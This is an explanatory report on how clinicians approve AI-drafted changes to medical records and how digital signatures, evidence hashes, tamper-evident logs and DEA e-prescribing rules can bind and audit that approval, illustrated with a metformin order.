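# Clinician Approval and Cryptographic Sign-Off for AI-Suggested Changes to Medical Data

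## Who approves an AI-suggested change to a medical record

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software and data a hospital or clinic uses to keep patient records. AI systems now draft some of its contents, including visit notes, orders for drugs and tests, and billing codes. An AI-suggested change is any addition, edit or deletion that such a system proposes, and in most products it takes effect only after a clinician approves it. Sign-off means that an authorised clinician approves the change and takes responsibility for it. Cryptographic sign-off adds a digital signature, a value computed from the exact content of the change, which makes it possible to check later who approved the change and whether anyone has altered it since. In some designs, the signature also covers the lab results, drug labels or guidelines that the AI system cited to support the change.

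A medical record mixes prose with structured fields. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, a help page for clinicians who query records through a chatbot, lists clinical notes, medications, conditions, encounters (visits and hospital stays) and laboratory results. Nurses supply much of the rest. *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (Pennic, 2026) lists flowsheets (grids of timed observations), fluid intake and output, vital signs, and the medication administration record, where nurses log the doses they give. The difference between prose and fields matters because other software acts on the fields. For example, discontinuing a drug order takes effect at the pharmacy, but writing about stopping the drug in a note does not.

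A few companies supply most electronic health record software. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that Epic, the largest, has 43.7% of the acute-care market and records on more than 325 million patients. Its competitors include Oracle Health, which sells the system formerly known as Cerner, and MEDITECH.

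### From draft to use

For example, a patient with type 2 diabetes takes metformin, a tablet that lowers blood sugar, and a blood test shows an eGFR of 28. The eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate) estimates how well the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size, and 28 is low. An AI tool in the EHR reads the result and drafts an order to stop metformin, citing the minimum eGFR of 30 in the drug's label.

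The patient is invented, but the limit comes from FDA (2016), in which the American drug regulator required labels to state that metformin is ruled out below an eGFR of 30 and should be stopped if a patient's eGFR later falls below 30. Between 30 and 45, starting the drug is not recommended, and prescribers should weigh benefits and risks for patients already taking it. The danger is lactic acidosis, a build-up of lactic acid in the blood that can kill. The proposal therefore looks right, but a clinician still has to judge whether an eGFR of 28 reflects lasting kidney disease or a few days of dehydration. The clinician also has to decide what replaces the metformin, because untreated diabetes damages the eyes, nerves, kidneys and heart.

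The draft stays in the EHR as a pending item that nobody else acts on. The clinician opens it, compares it with the chart, and edits, rejects or signs it. Her signature makes the order active. The pharmacy stops supplying the tablets, they come off the nurse's list of due doses, and the patient sees an updated medication list in the online portal.

Copies of the record can also reach other organisations. Those using Epic's software exchanged 9 billion records in a year, according to company figures reported in Fierce Healthcare, so a hospital in another state may soon list metformin as stopped. More than 300 health systems also use Epic's AI-generated chart summaries. A wrong entry signed today can reappear in a summary that another clinician reads next month, when correcting the original order may no longer be enough.

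### One patient's record and the rules for everyone

A note, a diagnosis list and a medication order each concern one patient, but an EHR also holds shared logic that applies to many. An alert rule shows a warning when certain conditions are met. An order set is a prepared group of orders for a common situation, such as admission with pneumonia. A dosing limit blocks or flags a dose outside a permitted range. AI systems can propose changes to this shared logic too. For example, a tool might suggest that the hospital's metformin warning appear at an eGFR of 45 instead of 30.

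Approving a change to a hospital-wide threshold alters what every prescriber in the hospital sees. No clinician checks the change against a particular patient when it is signed, and a mistake repeats until somebody notices a pattern. A doctor who may stop metformin for her own patient does not necessarily have authority to change the threshold for everyone else's, and hospitals commonly give such decisions to a committee of clinicians, pharmacists and informatics staff. Before treating someone as a "credentialed clinician", the hospital must therefore check the person's identity, licence and authority for the particular act.

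Metformin's history shows how shared logic can become outdated. Until 2016, the label used blood creatinine, a single laboratory value, to assess kidney function. After reviewing newer studies, the FDA concluded that patients with mild impairment, and some with moderate impairment, could take the drug safely. It changed the label to use eGFR, which also accounts for factors such as age and sex. About 14.4 million Americans had filled a metformin prescription at an outpatient pharmacy in 2014. A hospital that kept the creatinine rule in its alerts would have continued to steer doctors away from prescribing the drug to some patients who could now take it. This failure is likely, but the FDA's notice, which concerns labels, does not document a case of it.

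### What AI tools draft in late 2026

Most public descriptions of these tools come from the companies that sell them. They describe what a product should do, which may differ from how clinicians use it when they are busy.

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models by how much they are allowed to do. At the lowest level, a model only explains general facts, such as what an MRI scan is. At the next level it extracts or summarises existing data, and above that it makes recommendations about a patient. At the highest level, an agent, a model that plans steps and operates other software, works under supervision. The paper's example is a system that assembles earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for sign-off. The metformin proposal is at this level, and the large vendors now sell products that draft orders this way.

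The charting tool in Art, Epic's clinical assistant, turns the conversation between patient and clinician into a draft note. Epic says clinicians in more than 70 specialties use it. Epic describes a visit at Ochsner Health in Louisiana where a physician assistant spent the first fifteen minutes examining a patient's incisions after open heart surgery, while Art drafted orders for the ointments and medications she had discussed, along with notes for her to review. At the Texas health system Memorial Hermann (2026), Art also drafts follow-up notes on test results, and clinicians can edit these notes before the patient sees them. In December 2025, Becker's Hospital Review described a tool Epic was planning that comes close to the metformin case. It would prepare orders during the visit, with suggestions based on labs and guidelines.

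Oracle's products follow the same pattern. Oracle (2026) announced in February that its agent drafts orders for lab tests, imaging, new and refilled prescriptions and follow-up appointments, which physicians review and approve. The software completes each order using the patient's order history, the physician's favourites and the organisation's preferences. These inputs will make a draft look familiar to the physician, but they are not a medical reason for the order. In August Oracle (2026) added suggested billing codes, which clinicians confirm before submission, and stated that clinicians remain responsible for reviewing, editing and signing all documentation. The nursing agent that Pennic describes converts bedside speech into typed fields, so a misheard number becomes data that other software can use directly.

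An AI agent described as "autonomous" may still leave approval to a clinician. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) refers to autonomous agents "handling inpatient pharmacy and infusion chart prep" at Advocate Health. (Agent Factory is Epic's platform for building agents, which early adopters now use and Epic expects to release widely in 2027.) HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) describes a more modest role for the pharmacy agent, which summarises the patient's history, medications and progress notes before a pharmacist verifies the order. Other agents at Advocate do automate parts of infusion scheduling and patient messaging. Even the pharmacy agent's summary matters for sign-off, because a pharmacist who relies on it is judging the order on evidence that the AI selected.

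Heidi, which began with note-taking software, launched agents in October 2026 that work across a clinic's programs. *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the agents can run on a schedule over a clinician's whole patient list, for instance to find overdue screenings, and present finished drafts for sign-off. Clinicians may then approve drafts in batches, long after the visits that would have given them context. On the financial side, MEDITECH's agents research why an insurer refused a claim and draft the appeal, HIT Consultant reported in March 2026.

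Outside AI systems have had narrower access so far. The ChatGPT connection to Epic is read-only, and OpenAI states that it cannot update records or place orders. Access in the other direction is already less restricted. Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, reported in October that Epic's own agents can now perform tasks in other companies' software. Deans (2026), in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*, reported that an Epic executive said in November that the company would also let outside agents connect to Epic in 2027, but did not specify which clinical functions they could use. That choice will determine whether an outside agent can only read an eGFR or can also queue an order because of it.

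A hospital may not switch on every AI feature its vendor offers. Diaz (2026) reported in *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features* that Epic lists about 120 AI features and that Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, is holding off on 50 of them while it plans a gradual rollout with clinical oversight. Two hospitals with the same software may therefore ask for approval at different points.

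A pilot in Utah lets a chatbot from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions without any clinician's approval. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Utah is the first US state to allow this. State and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived those requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). As of July 2026, the state's medical board wanted the pilot halted.

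### A click and a signature

To approve a change in an EHR, a clinician usually enters a password or taps a badge, opens the draft and presses a button marked "Sign". The system changes the draft's status and adds a line to its audit log, the record of who viewed, changed or signed what, and when. That line may be accurate, but the link between the clinician's name and the text of the order depends on the vendor's software and its administrators. If a software fault or an administrator later alters the order, the log can still show her name and the original time beside words she never saw.

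Software computes a digital signature from the exact data of the change and a private key that only the signer should control. If anyone later alters a single character of that data, the signature fails verification. This verifiable tie between a named signer and the exact change approved is called signature binding. It lets an outsider, such as a court or another hospital, check that the signer approved the change without relying on the audit log alone.

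Evidence binding is a verifiable tie between a change and the exact patient data and medical sources offered as its justification. One way to create it is for the clinician to sign, together with the order, an evidence list that names each source with its version and hash (a short value computed from the data, which changes if the data change). Ordinary links help clinicians check sources. In the summaries Epic describes, for example, each point links to the note behind it. To serve as evidence binding, such a link would also have to point to a fixed version of the note and stay attached to whatever the clinician then signed.

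Some evidence does not come from a document that can be cited. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) describes Epic's Best Care Choices for My Patient, which uses a database of 320 million de-identified patients to show how similar patients fared on different treatments. The same query may give a different answer as the database grows, so binding this evidence to the sign-off would mean saving the answer the clinician saw.

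A signature does not show whether the signer thought about what she signed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite available evidence against it, and a clinician affected by it produces the same signature as one who reviewed the change carefully.

### Four questions about one order

Suppose a clinician has signed the order to stop metformin, and a colleague reviewing it a month later wants to know who approved it. The log shows an account name, but someone else may have used the account at an unlocked workstation, or the account may belong to someone without authority to change this patient's drugs.

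She would also ask what that person approved. The screen may have read "Stop metformin" while the draft also made another change, such as adding stage 4 chronic kidney disease to the diagnosis list. An eGFR of 28 falls in the range for stage 4, but the diagnosis requires abnormal kidney function for at least three months, which one blood test cannot establish. A signature over the whole draft would at least show whether the diagnosis was in it.

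The evidence for a suggested change should also be identified precisely. "eGFR 28" should lead to one laboratory result, from one sample, belonging to this patient. "The metformin label" is ambiguous, since the FDA's 2016 notice listed 21 brand-name products that contain the drug, and manufacturers revise their labels. FDA's *METFORMIN HYDROCHLORIDE tablets, for oral use* (2026), the agency's electronic copy of one such label, can be cited precisely because it carries a document identifier and an effective date of 4 February 2026.

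Her last question is whether that evidence is still current when she signs. Suppose that on Monday the AI drafted an order to stop the drug, based on the result of 28. The patient had been dehydrated, and a repeat test on Wednesday gave 41. The clinician signed on Thursday with Monday's figure on the screen. Her identity is certain, the order is intact and both citations are accurate, but she has stopped the drug when the label's instruction at 41 is to weigh the benefits and risks of continuing it.

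## What a digital signature can and cannot prove

The colleague reviewing the metformin order can answer some of her questions by checking its digital signature, a calculation that anyone can repeat. A signature lets others verify who signed the data and whether it has changed since, according to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the American standards agency's list of approved methods. Both assurances apply only to the data that was signed. If the software signs only the text of the order, the signature does not cover the eGFR result, the drug label or what the clinician's screen showed.

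### Assembling the statement

If an AI drafts an order on Monday and a clinician opens it on Thursday, the software must determine what to present for her signature.

A digital signature is made over bytes, and the same medication order can be written as bytes in many ways. One system may store the drug before the dose, and another may write 500 mg as 0.5 g. The versions mean the same thing to a clinician but have different hashes, so a signature made over one fails against the other. The software therefore converts the order to a fixed format that specifies field order, units, dates and spacing.

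Banks met this problem years ago with electronic cheques. A post in the mailing-list thread *Digital signatures have a big problem with meaning* describes a project that wanted to sign payments in XML, a text format for structured data, but send only the original payment fields with the signature attached. The recipient had to rebuild the XML before checking the signature, but XML had no single correct way to encode the fields, so the rebuilt version might not match the signed one. In the same thread, Wheeler and Wheeler (2005) quoted the security researcher Peter Gutmann, who thought that even formats with strict encoding rules went wrong too often in practice and that only a bit-for-bit copy was safe. A hospital therefore needs to keep the exact bytes the clinician signed, as well as the database fields the pharmacy uses.

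Next, the software hashes the order. A hash function, written H, turns data of any length into a value of fixed length, 256 bits (32 bytes) for the common function SHA-256. Anyone can compute the value. Changing "stop" to "hold" in the order produces an unrelated value. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 value, so the hash can stand in for the order.

The evidence list comes next. Its laboratory entry identifies a single result from a single sample and includes a version number, because laboratories sometimes correct a result under the same identifier. The label entry gives the document identifier, the effective date and the exact passage about an eGFR below 30. The list also includes the AI model's version and a hash of its prompt, which contains the instructions and patient data that the software gave the model. A reviewer can use the prompt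 to check which results the model had, although the prompt is not itself medical evidence.

The software also saves and hashes a record of what the clinician's screen showed, including which sections of the page she left closed. It then combines everything into one short statement, M.

| Part of the statement M | In the metformin order |
|---|---|
| Hash of the change | The order to stop metformin, in the fixed format |
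| Hash of the evidence list | Monday's eGFR of 28, the label passage, the model version and the prompt |
| Hash of the display | The page as the clinician saw it |
| Record version | Version 118 of the patient's record, which the AI tool read |
| Signer and role | The clinician's name and licence number, acting as prescriber |
| Time | Thursday, 10:04, by the hospital's clock |

### Signing and checking

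The clinician's private key has a matching public key, which anyone may have. Signing takes the private key and the statement and produces the signature, σ. Checking takes the public key, the statement and the signature:

`σ = Sign(private key, M)`

`Verify(public key, M, σ) = accept or reject`

NIST approved three families of methods in the 2023 edition of the standard: RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA. RSA is the easiest to follow with small numbers. The public key is a pair of numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. Writing h for the hash of M, the formulas are:

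`signing: σ = h^d mod n`

`verifying: accept if σ^e mod n = h`

Here, "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. If n = 33, e = 3, d = 7 and the hash of the statement is 4, the signature is 4⁷ mod 33, which is 16. A verifier computes 16³ mod 33, gets 4, and accepts. If someone has altered the statement so that it hashes to 5, the verifier still gets 4 from the signature and rejects it because the two values differ. In real use, n has at least 2,048 bits, and the software pads the hash before signing it. A forger would need d, and the known way to get d from the public key is to split n into its prime factors, which nobody has publicly done for a number of that size.

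Hospitals keep records for decades, and the method used to sign a record may stop being secure in that time. NIST has issued signature standards meant to withstand quantum computers and is developing another based on the FALCON algorithm. A hospital can also renew an old signature by adding a timestamp made with a stronger method while the old method is still secure.

A public key is a number that doesn't identify its owner. A certificate links the key to a person through a short statement of ownership signed by a certificate authority. The hospital's server checks the authority's signature, the certificate's dates and whether the authority has revoked the certificate. The clinician's licence needs a separate check, because a medical board can suspend it while the certificate is still valid. The server also checks whether the hospital allows the clinician to change this patient's drugs. It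 stores the dated results of these checks with the signature, because a reviewer may be unable to determine later whether the licence was valid at the time of signing.

The time in the statement comes from the hospital's own clock, which an administrator can reset. To get an independent time, the server sends a hash of the signature to an outside timestamping service, which returns a token tying that hash to a time. The token proves that the signature existed by that time.

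Most timestamping services sign their tokens with a key, which someone could also steal. *Keyless Signatures' Infrastructure* (Buldas, Kroonmaa and Laanoja, 2013) describes a service that avoids this problem. The service, run by their Estonian company Guardtime, collects hashes from all its customers in one-second rounds and combines each round into a single value. It links those values and periodically publishes the result in widely read media. Backdating a document would require fitting a new hash under a value that is already public, which the hash function makes infeasible. The service still uses keys to establish who sent a request, but the proof of time does not depend on keeping a key secret.

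Finally, the server logs the statement, the signature, the token and the results of the certificate and licence checks, and activates the order.

### What slips through when a part is missing

If a clinician signs a statement containing only an order number, her name and the time, a software fault could later change the order from "stop metformin" to "stop metformin and start glipizide", another diabetes drug. The signature would still verify because it doesn't cover the order's text. If the signed statement also includes a hash of the change, the altered order no longer matches it. An administrator could replace the hash with one computed from the altered text, but would need the clinician's private key to sign the new statement.

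If the evidence list doesn't include hashes, its sources can change without detection. For example, the list might hold a web address for the metformin label. When the manufacturer revises the label, the new text appears at the same address, and a reviewer who follows the link a year later may read a passage that wasn't there when the clinician signed. Hospital records can change too. If the laboratory corrects Monday's result from 28 to 82 because a technician swapped the digits, the order will seem to rest on a normal result. A hash can reveal the change but can't restore the original, so the hospital also has to keep a copy of each source as it stood when the clinician signed.

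Without the certificate check, a signature would pass even if the hospital had revoked the key last month. If there is no outside timestamp, someone with a stolen key can sign today and enter last year's date.

#### A screen that differs from the data

Designers of signing software have long aimed for "what you see is what you sign". Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the slogan intrinsically wrong, because nobody sees the bits they sign. People see one representation of the bits, chosen by software. A clinician could therefore see a page that reads "Stop metformin" and validly sign data that also adds a diagnosis of kidney disease.

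In February 2025, attackers stole more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, even though at least three people had to approve transfers from its main reserve. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the attackers had tampered with the web page on which the signers reviewed requests. The page showed a routine internal transfer, but the data they signed gave the attackers control of the reserve. The signatures were valid, and requiring three of them did not help because all the signers relied on the same web page. The signers' own devices could in principle have revealed the difference, but the data were not in a form that people can read.

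Hashing the displayed page helps reviewers investigate ordinary faults. If a reviewer suspects that the page cut off part of the order, she can open the saved page, confirm that it matches the signed hash and compare it with the data. The hash gives much weaker protection against an attacker who controls the workstation, because the compromised software would also save the page and compute the hash, so it could show the clinician one page and save another.

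A stronger arrangement fixes how data are displayed. Scheibelhofer's *What You See Is What You Sign* proposes a trustworthy viewer for XML documents that uses signed stylesheets, the files that control layout, so that the signer and a later verifier can produce the same view from the same data. Simple formats also help, because a page without scripts or hidden sections can mislead the signer in fewer ways. Rivas and colleagues recommend devices that display readable content independently of the computer, and suggest that an internal service checking each request against fixed rules might have stopped the theft. A hospital could use such a service to reject any signed order containing a field that the approved page does not display.

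#### A newer result

Suppose Wednesday's repeat test had given an eGFR of 52 instead of 41. That is above both of the label's thresholds, so the stated reason for stopping metformin would no longer apply. If the clinician still signed Monday's draft, a signature over the change, the evidence and the display would verify, because the signed data doesn't include Wednesday's result, which the AI never read.

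The record version makes the fault detectable. The AI read version 118 of the patient's record, and Wednesday's result created version 119. When the signature arrives, the server compares the numbers and holds the order until the clinician has looked at the new result. If the server fails to do this, a reviewer can still establish afterwards from the signed version number that the draft was out of date.

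In a busy ward, though, a record may change every few minutes. A nurse who enters a temperature creates a new version, and if the server refused every outdated draft, clinicians would soon learn to press "Sign" again without looking. A narrower check repeats only the searches behind the evidence list. The server retrieves the patient's latest eGFR, compares it with the one in the list and ignores the temperature. But it also misses new facts outside those searches, such as a note that the patient has been vomiting.

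In both designs, the server has to check the record and activate the order in one indivisible step, or a new result may arrive between the two. Neither design can catch a result of 52 that has not reached the record because it is still in the laboratory's computer or at another hospital.

### Finding deleted entries

Even valid signatures on every order cannot prove that the record is complete. If a signed order harmed a patient and the hospital deletes the whole entry, every remaining signature still verifies. Mih (2026) writes in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a draft internet specification, that an outsider who receives a collection of signed records cannot tell an honest archive from one that selectively leaves records out.

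A hash chain closes part of this gap. Each entry in the log gets a value that depends on the entry and on the value before it:

`c₁ = H(entry 1)`

`cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ || entry i)`

The two bars mean the software joins the data end to end before hashing. Deleting or altering entry 5 changes c₅ and every later value. An auditor who noted the latest value last month will find that recomputing it from the log now gives a different result.

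Checking a chain becomes slower as it grows, because an auditor who wants to confirm that one old order is in the log has to recompute every link from that order to the latest value. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that a single check on a chain of 80 million events might need 800 megabytes of data. Their own design uses a Merkle tree and reduced this to 3 kilobytes.

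A Merkle tree hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the pairs together, and continues until one value, the root, covers the whole log. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification for public logs of website certificates, define the two kinds of hash as follows:

`leaf = H(0x00 || entry)`

`node = H(0x01 || left || right)`

The different prefixes stop anyone from presenting an internal node as an entry. The specification gives the example of a log with seven entries, numbered 0 to 6. To prove that entry 3 is present, the log supplies three hashes. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines it with the hash of entry 2. She combines the result with the hash covering entries 0 and 1, then with the hash covering entries 4 to 6. If the final hash matches the published root, the log contains entry 3 exactly as she has it.

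Each step up the tree doubles the number of entries covered, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A log twice as long needs 21 hashes. With a hash chain of 1,048,576 entries, checking the first entry would take the hashes of all the others, about 33.5 megabytes.

The tree also supports a consistency proof, which shows that today's log contains last month's log unchanged, with new entries only at the end. For the million-entry log, the proof needs at most 21 hashes, by the limit Laurie and colleagues give. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for a hospital, since Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or about 151 million a day.

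These methods let somebody who checks detect tampering, but they do not prevent it. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor, and point out that a log operator who knows that nobody will check an entry can alter it unnoticed. A dishonest operator can also keep two versions of the log and show one to the regulator and the other to the patient's lawyer. Each version passes every test when checked alone, and Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks cannot rule this out.

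An outside witness receives the log's latest root, checks that it extends the last root it accepted, and adds its own signature. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that nobody has rewritten the log, but several are needed to detect whether different readers have been shown different versions. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, a reader can require signatures from a set number of witnesses before trusting any proof. The engineer Filippo Valsorda describes software built this way, in which users check proofs that an entry is in the log instead of relying, as the certificate logs did, on signed promises that it would appear.

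Those logs are mostly public, and a hospital cannot publish its patients' orders. Under Mih's draft, the organisation keeps the entries to itself and sends witnesses only a small signed checkpoint, which reveals how many entries the log has and how often the organisation reports. A hospital can insert a backdated entry only until the next checkpoint is witnessed, so if it sends one every hour, it has roughly an hour plus the witness's delay. Mih also concedes that witnesses cannot show whether the hospital logged every order, or whether it keeps a second log that it never reported.

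### Whether the log should be a blockchain

Heston argued in 2026 for blockchain audit trails, using Estonia as an example. A blockchain is a log copied across many computers, which add to it under shared rules. Yeung (2021), in *The Health Care Sector’s Experience of Blockchain*, attributes its appeal to the fact that entries can only be added, cryptography protects them, all participants share the ledger, and no single machine controls it. These features suit an audit trail well because, after a patient is harmed, the hospital has a motive to alter the log and also runs the computers that hold it. If other hospitals, an insurer and a regulator have copies, the hospital's administrators cannot secretly change them all.

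The objection is that an ordinary signed log with outside witnesses gives the same tamper evidence. If the hospital rewrites an old entry, the log's new root will not extend the one the witnesses hold, so they will refuse to sign it. The witnesses don't need a copy of the entries and don't help decide what goes into the log.

Open blockchains such as Bitcoin's are built for strangers with no reason to trust one another. Health care projects can instead choose a permissioned blockchain, in which an authority decides who may take part. Yeung notes that this is faster and needs less computing, because the members are known and the authority can exclude those who misbehave. But it relies on named institutions to behave honestly, as does a log with named witnesses. Copying patient data to every participant would be hard to justify on privacy grounds, so designers can keep the data in the hospital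 and put only hashes on the shared ledger. The other participants then hold something much like a witness's checkpoint.

Estonia's record supports the objection at least as well as it supports Heston. The example uses Guardtime's system. Buldas and colleagues (2013) describe hash trees, a linked "hash calendar" and published roots without using the word blockchain. Guardtime later called the same calendar a "Calendar Blockchain" in a data sheet. In *Blockchain-based application at a governmental level*, Semenzin, Rozas Domingo and Hassan (2022) call Estonia the "alleged" first country to build blockchain into its national infrastructure. They found that officials and technical experts disagreed about what should count as blockchain.

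A blockchain adds something when organisations must share one record but cannot agree on who should run it. For example, two hospitals and an insurer might dispute which of them changed a medication list first. Yeung sees the real value in cases like this, where computation can make up for a lack of trust between institutions. If one hospital destroys its copy of the record, the other organisations also still have full copies from which to restore it. A witness with only a checkpoint can prove that something is missing but cannot restore it. An encrypted backup held elsewhere would also make recovery possible.

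For sign-off inside one hospital, the witnessed log is the simpler choice and loses no tamper evidence. Mastari (2026), in *Auditable medical AI in surgery*, reaches a similar position in a proposal for surgical AI. It calls for linked hashes, a fixed data format and a trusted starting point, and treats distributed ledgers and outside timestamps as optional. (Mastari runs a company that developed related specifications, and the article reports no clinical data.)

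Hospitals have little experience with either option. Yeung found that health care organisations had experimented with blockchain since 2016 but had not used it at scale. The witness network that Transparency.dev describes has 15 devices and was developed around logs for software. Mih's specification is a first draft. A hospital that wanted witnesses now would probably have to recruit them itself, perhaps from a neighbouring hospital or a professional body.

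### Stolen keys, guessable values and corrections

A signature identifies a key, and how reliably that key identifies a person depends on how the hospital guards it. Many systems would keep clinicians' keys on a server and release them after a password or a badge tap. A resident who knows the attending physician's password can then sign as the attending, and so can anyone at the attending's unlocked workstation. These signatures verify exactly as the attending's own would. Keeping the key on a personal device that asks for a PIN or fingerprint each time makes it harder to sign as someone else, although a clinician can still give a colleague the device and its PIN.

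When a clinician reports a stolen key, the certificate authority revokes it, and the timestamps separate signatures made before the revocation from later ones. Orders signed between the theft and the report are doubtful even though they verify correctly, so the hospital has to ask the clinician about each one. A thief who stole the log's own signing key could forge new checkpoints but could not rewrite the history that Mih's witnesses already hold.

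Hashes can also leak the data they stand for. An eGFR is usually a whole number between 1 and 150. Someone who obtains the hash of a result and knows the format can hash all 150 possibilities in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. Adding the patient's name to the hashed data does not help if the attacker knows the name. The hash of a prompt is hardly safer when the prompt is a standard template with one laboratory value filled in.

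The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the software joins to the value before hashing:

`h = H(salt || value)`

With a random 128-bit salt, the attacker has to guess among 2¹²⁸ salts as well as 150 results, which is infeasible. Each item needs its own salt, and the hospital has to keep the salts as private as the values. To let an auditor check one result, the hospital gives her that result and its salt, without revealing the other items in the list. The label passage needs no salt because its text is public.

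Salts also make it easier to erase data when log entries must be kept. Mih's design leaves the hash in place when an organisation deletes the content behind it. If the hospital also destroys the salt, the remaining hash reveals practically nothing about the patient. Crosby and Wallach allow the log to delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others.

Signed entries will sometimes be wrong, and nobody can edit them without invalidating the signature. The clinician who discovers Wednesday's value of 52 therefore signs a new entry that restarts metformin, gives the reason and includes the hash of the original order. Both entries stay in the log, so a reader can see what was in force on Thursday and what replaced it.

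This works only if people find the correction. Another hospital may have received the first order with its signature, which will verify indefinitely, so software that checks a signature should also check the log for a later entry that replaces the order. The evidence lists help when an error starts elsewhere. If the laboratory corrects a result, the hospital can search the lists for that result's identifier to find each signed order that relied on it, instead of having someone read through the charts.

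### What a valid signature leaves open

If every check succeeds, the reviewer knows that someone or something used the clinician's private key to sign this exact statement. She also knows whose name the certificate authority had attached to the key, that the signature existed by a certain time, and that nobody has removed the entry since a witness first covered it. The law where the hospital operates determines whether this counts as a legally valid signature.

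A valid digital signature does not prove that the clinician read the order. Wheeler and Wheeler objected in 2005 that people were treating digital signatures as if they had the qualities of human ones, as though the calculation itself showed a person's understanding and consent. A saved copy of the display establishes at most what was on the clinician's screen, and time spent on the page is weak evidence of attention, since the clinician may have been on the telephone.

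The evidence can be false and still match its hash. If a nurse labelled the blood tube with the wrong patient's name, the signature will still verify even though the eGFR is another person's. Mih forbids organisations that use the draft from presenting witnessing as proof that a log's contents are accurate, because witnesses never see the contents.

Checking the signature and hashes also cannot prove that the cited evidence is relevant to the proposed change. Suppose the patient's eGFR had been 41, and the AI had proposed stopping metformin because the label advises against starting it when eGFR is between 30 and 45. The label passage would be genuine, the result would belong to the patient and every hash would match, but the advice is for patients who are not yet taking metformin.

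## What laws require of the clinician who signs

American law requires a digital signature on electronic prescriptions for controlled substances. For most other orders and notes, a hospital can meet its legal duties with a password and an audit log. Newer rules about AI deal mainly with whether a clinician reviews, or could review, the software's output. None of these rules requires the clinician to sign the supporting evidence along with the change.

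### Prescriptions for controlled substances

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) regulates drugs that people may abuse, which federal law sorts into five schedules. eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions*, the government's online text of 21 CFR Part 1311 as of 7 August 2026, sets the conditions for prescribing drugs in Schedules II to V electronically. Metformin is not a scheduled drug, so these rules don't apply to the order in the earlier example. Suppose the AI tool drafts a prescription for oxycodone, a Schedule II opioid, for a patient recovering from surgery.

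Before a doctor can sign it, someone has to verify her identity. A doctor in private practice gets her signing credential from an outside provider that meets federal standards, which checks her identity and issues the credential through two channels, such as post and telephone. A hospital may verify identity itself. Its credentialing office compares the doctor with her photo identification and confirms that her state licence and DEA registration are in good standing, and a separate department or outside company then issues the credential. Two people must act before she can sign in the software, and the hospital must withdraw her permission on the day it discovers that she has lost her token or that her registration has lapsed.

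To sign, the clinician opens a list of prescriptions for a single patient. The software must show the date, the patient's name, the drug, its strength and form, the quantity, the directions, and her name, address and DEA number. She marks each prescription as ready. While these details stay on the screen, the software displays a notice that authenticating means "you are legally signing the prescription(s)". She then supplies two of three things: a password or other secret, a fingerprint or other biometric, and a device separate from the computer. If anyone edits a prescription after she has marked it ready, she has to review it again. If anyone edits it after she signs, it is canceled. A prescription is also invalid if any required function was disabled when she signed.

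The digital signature usually comes from the software's private key. Part 1311 lets a doctor sign with her own key, but it also lets her two-factor login trigger the application to sign. In that case, a later check proves that the hospital's software signed this exact prescription. The link to the doctor depends on the login, so someone who had taken over the application could produce a valid signature without her.

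Part 1311 partly makes up for this by requiring monitoring. The software must analyse its audit trail every day and give every prescriber a monthly list of the controlled drugs issued in her name. A doctor who finds a prescription she never signed has one business day to tell the DEA and the people who manage access to the software. She can therefore catch a forgery that passes the cryptographic check if she reads the list and remembers what she signed.

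The signature may also stay in the hospital's archive. The software can send the pharmacy a prescription with a data field stating that the practitioner signed it, but without the signature itself. The pharmacist's system reads the field and may add its own signature on arrival. This second signature protects the prescription from later changes at the pharmacy, but the pharmacist cannot independently verify what the practitioner signed.

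The required screen does not include a diagnosis, a test result or a guideline. The AI could have drafted the oxycodone prescription from another patient's surgical note, and the doctor could still sign it and comply fully with the display and signature rules. She would have breached her separate duty to prescribe only for a legitimate medical purpose, but the signed data would not show why.

#### An AI as the doctor's assistant

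Part 1311 allows a practitioner's agent to enter the data for a prescription, but only the practitioner may sign it. The practitioner is responsible if a prescription prepared by an agent at her direction breaks the law. An AI draft fits this procedure easily, since the practitioner sees the same screen and takes the same steps whether a nurse or a program filled in the fields.

Comparing the software to a nurse works less well on the question of who chose the drug. A nurse who types "oxycodone 5 mg" normally does so because the doctor told her to. In Epic's account of the visit at Ochsner, the software did something similar, drafting orders that the physician assistant had discussed aloud. But a tool that reads the chart and proposes an opioid unprompted has made part of the medical judgment before the doctor looks. In a 2010 statement available from GovInfo, the DEA wrote that the practitioner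 must determine that the prescription has a legitimate medical purpose, and that the core responsibilities of prescribing "may not be delegated to anyone else". It described the agent's role in passing prescriptions to a pharmacy as limited.

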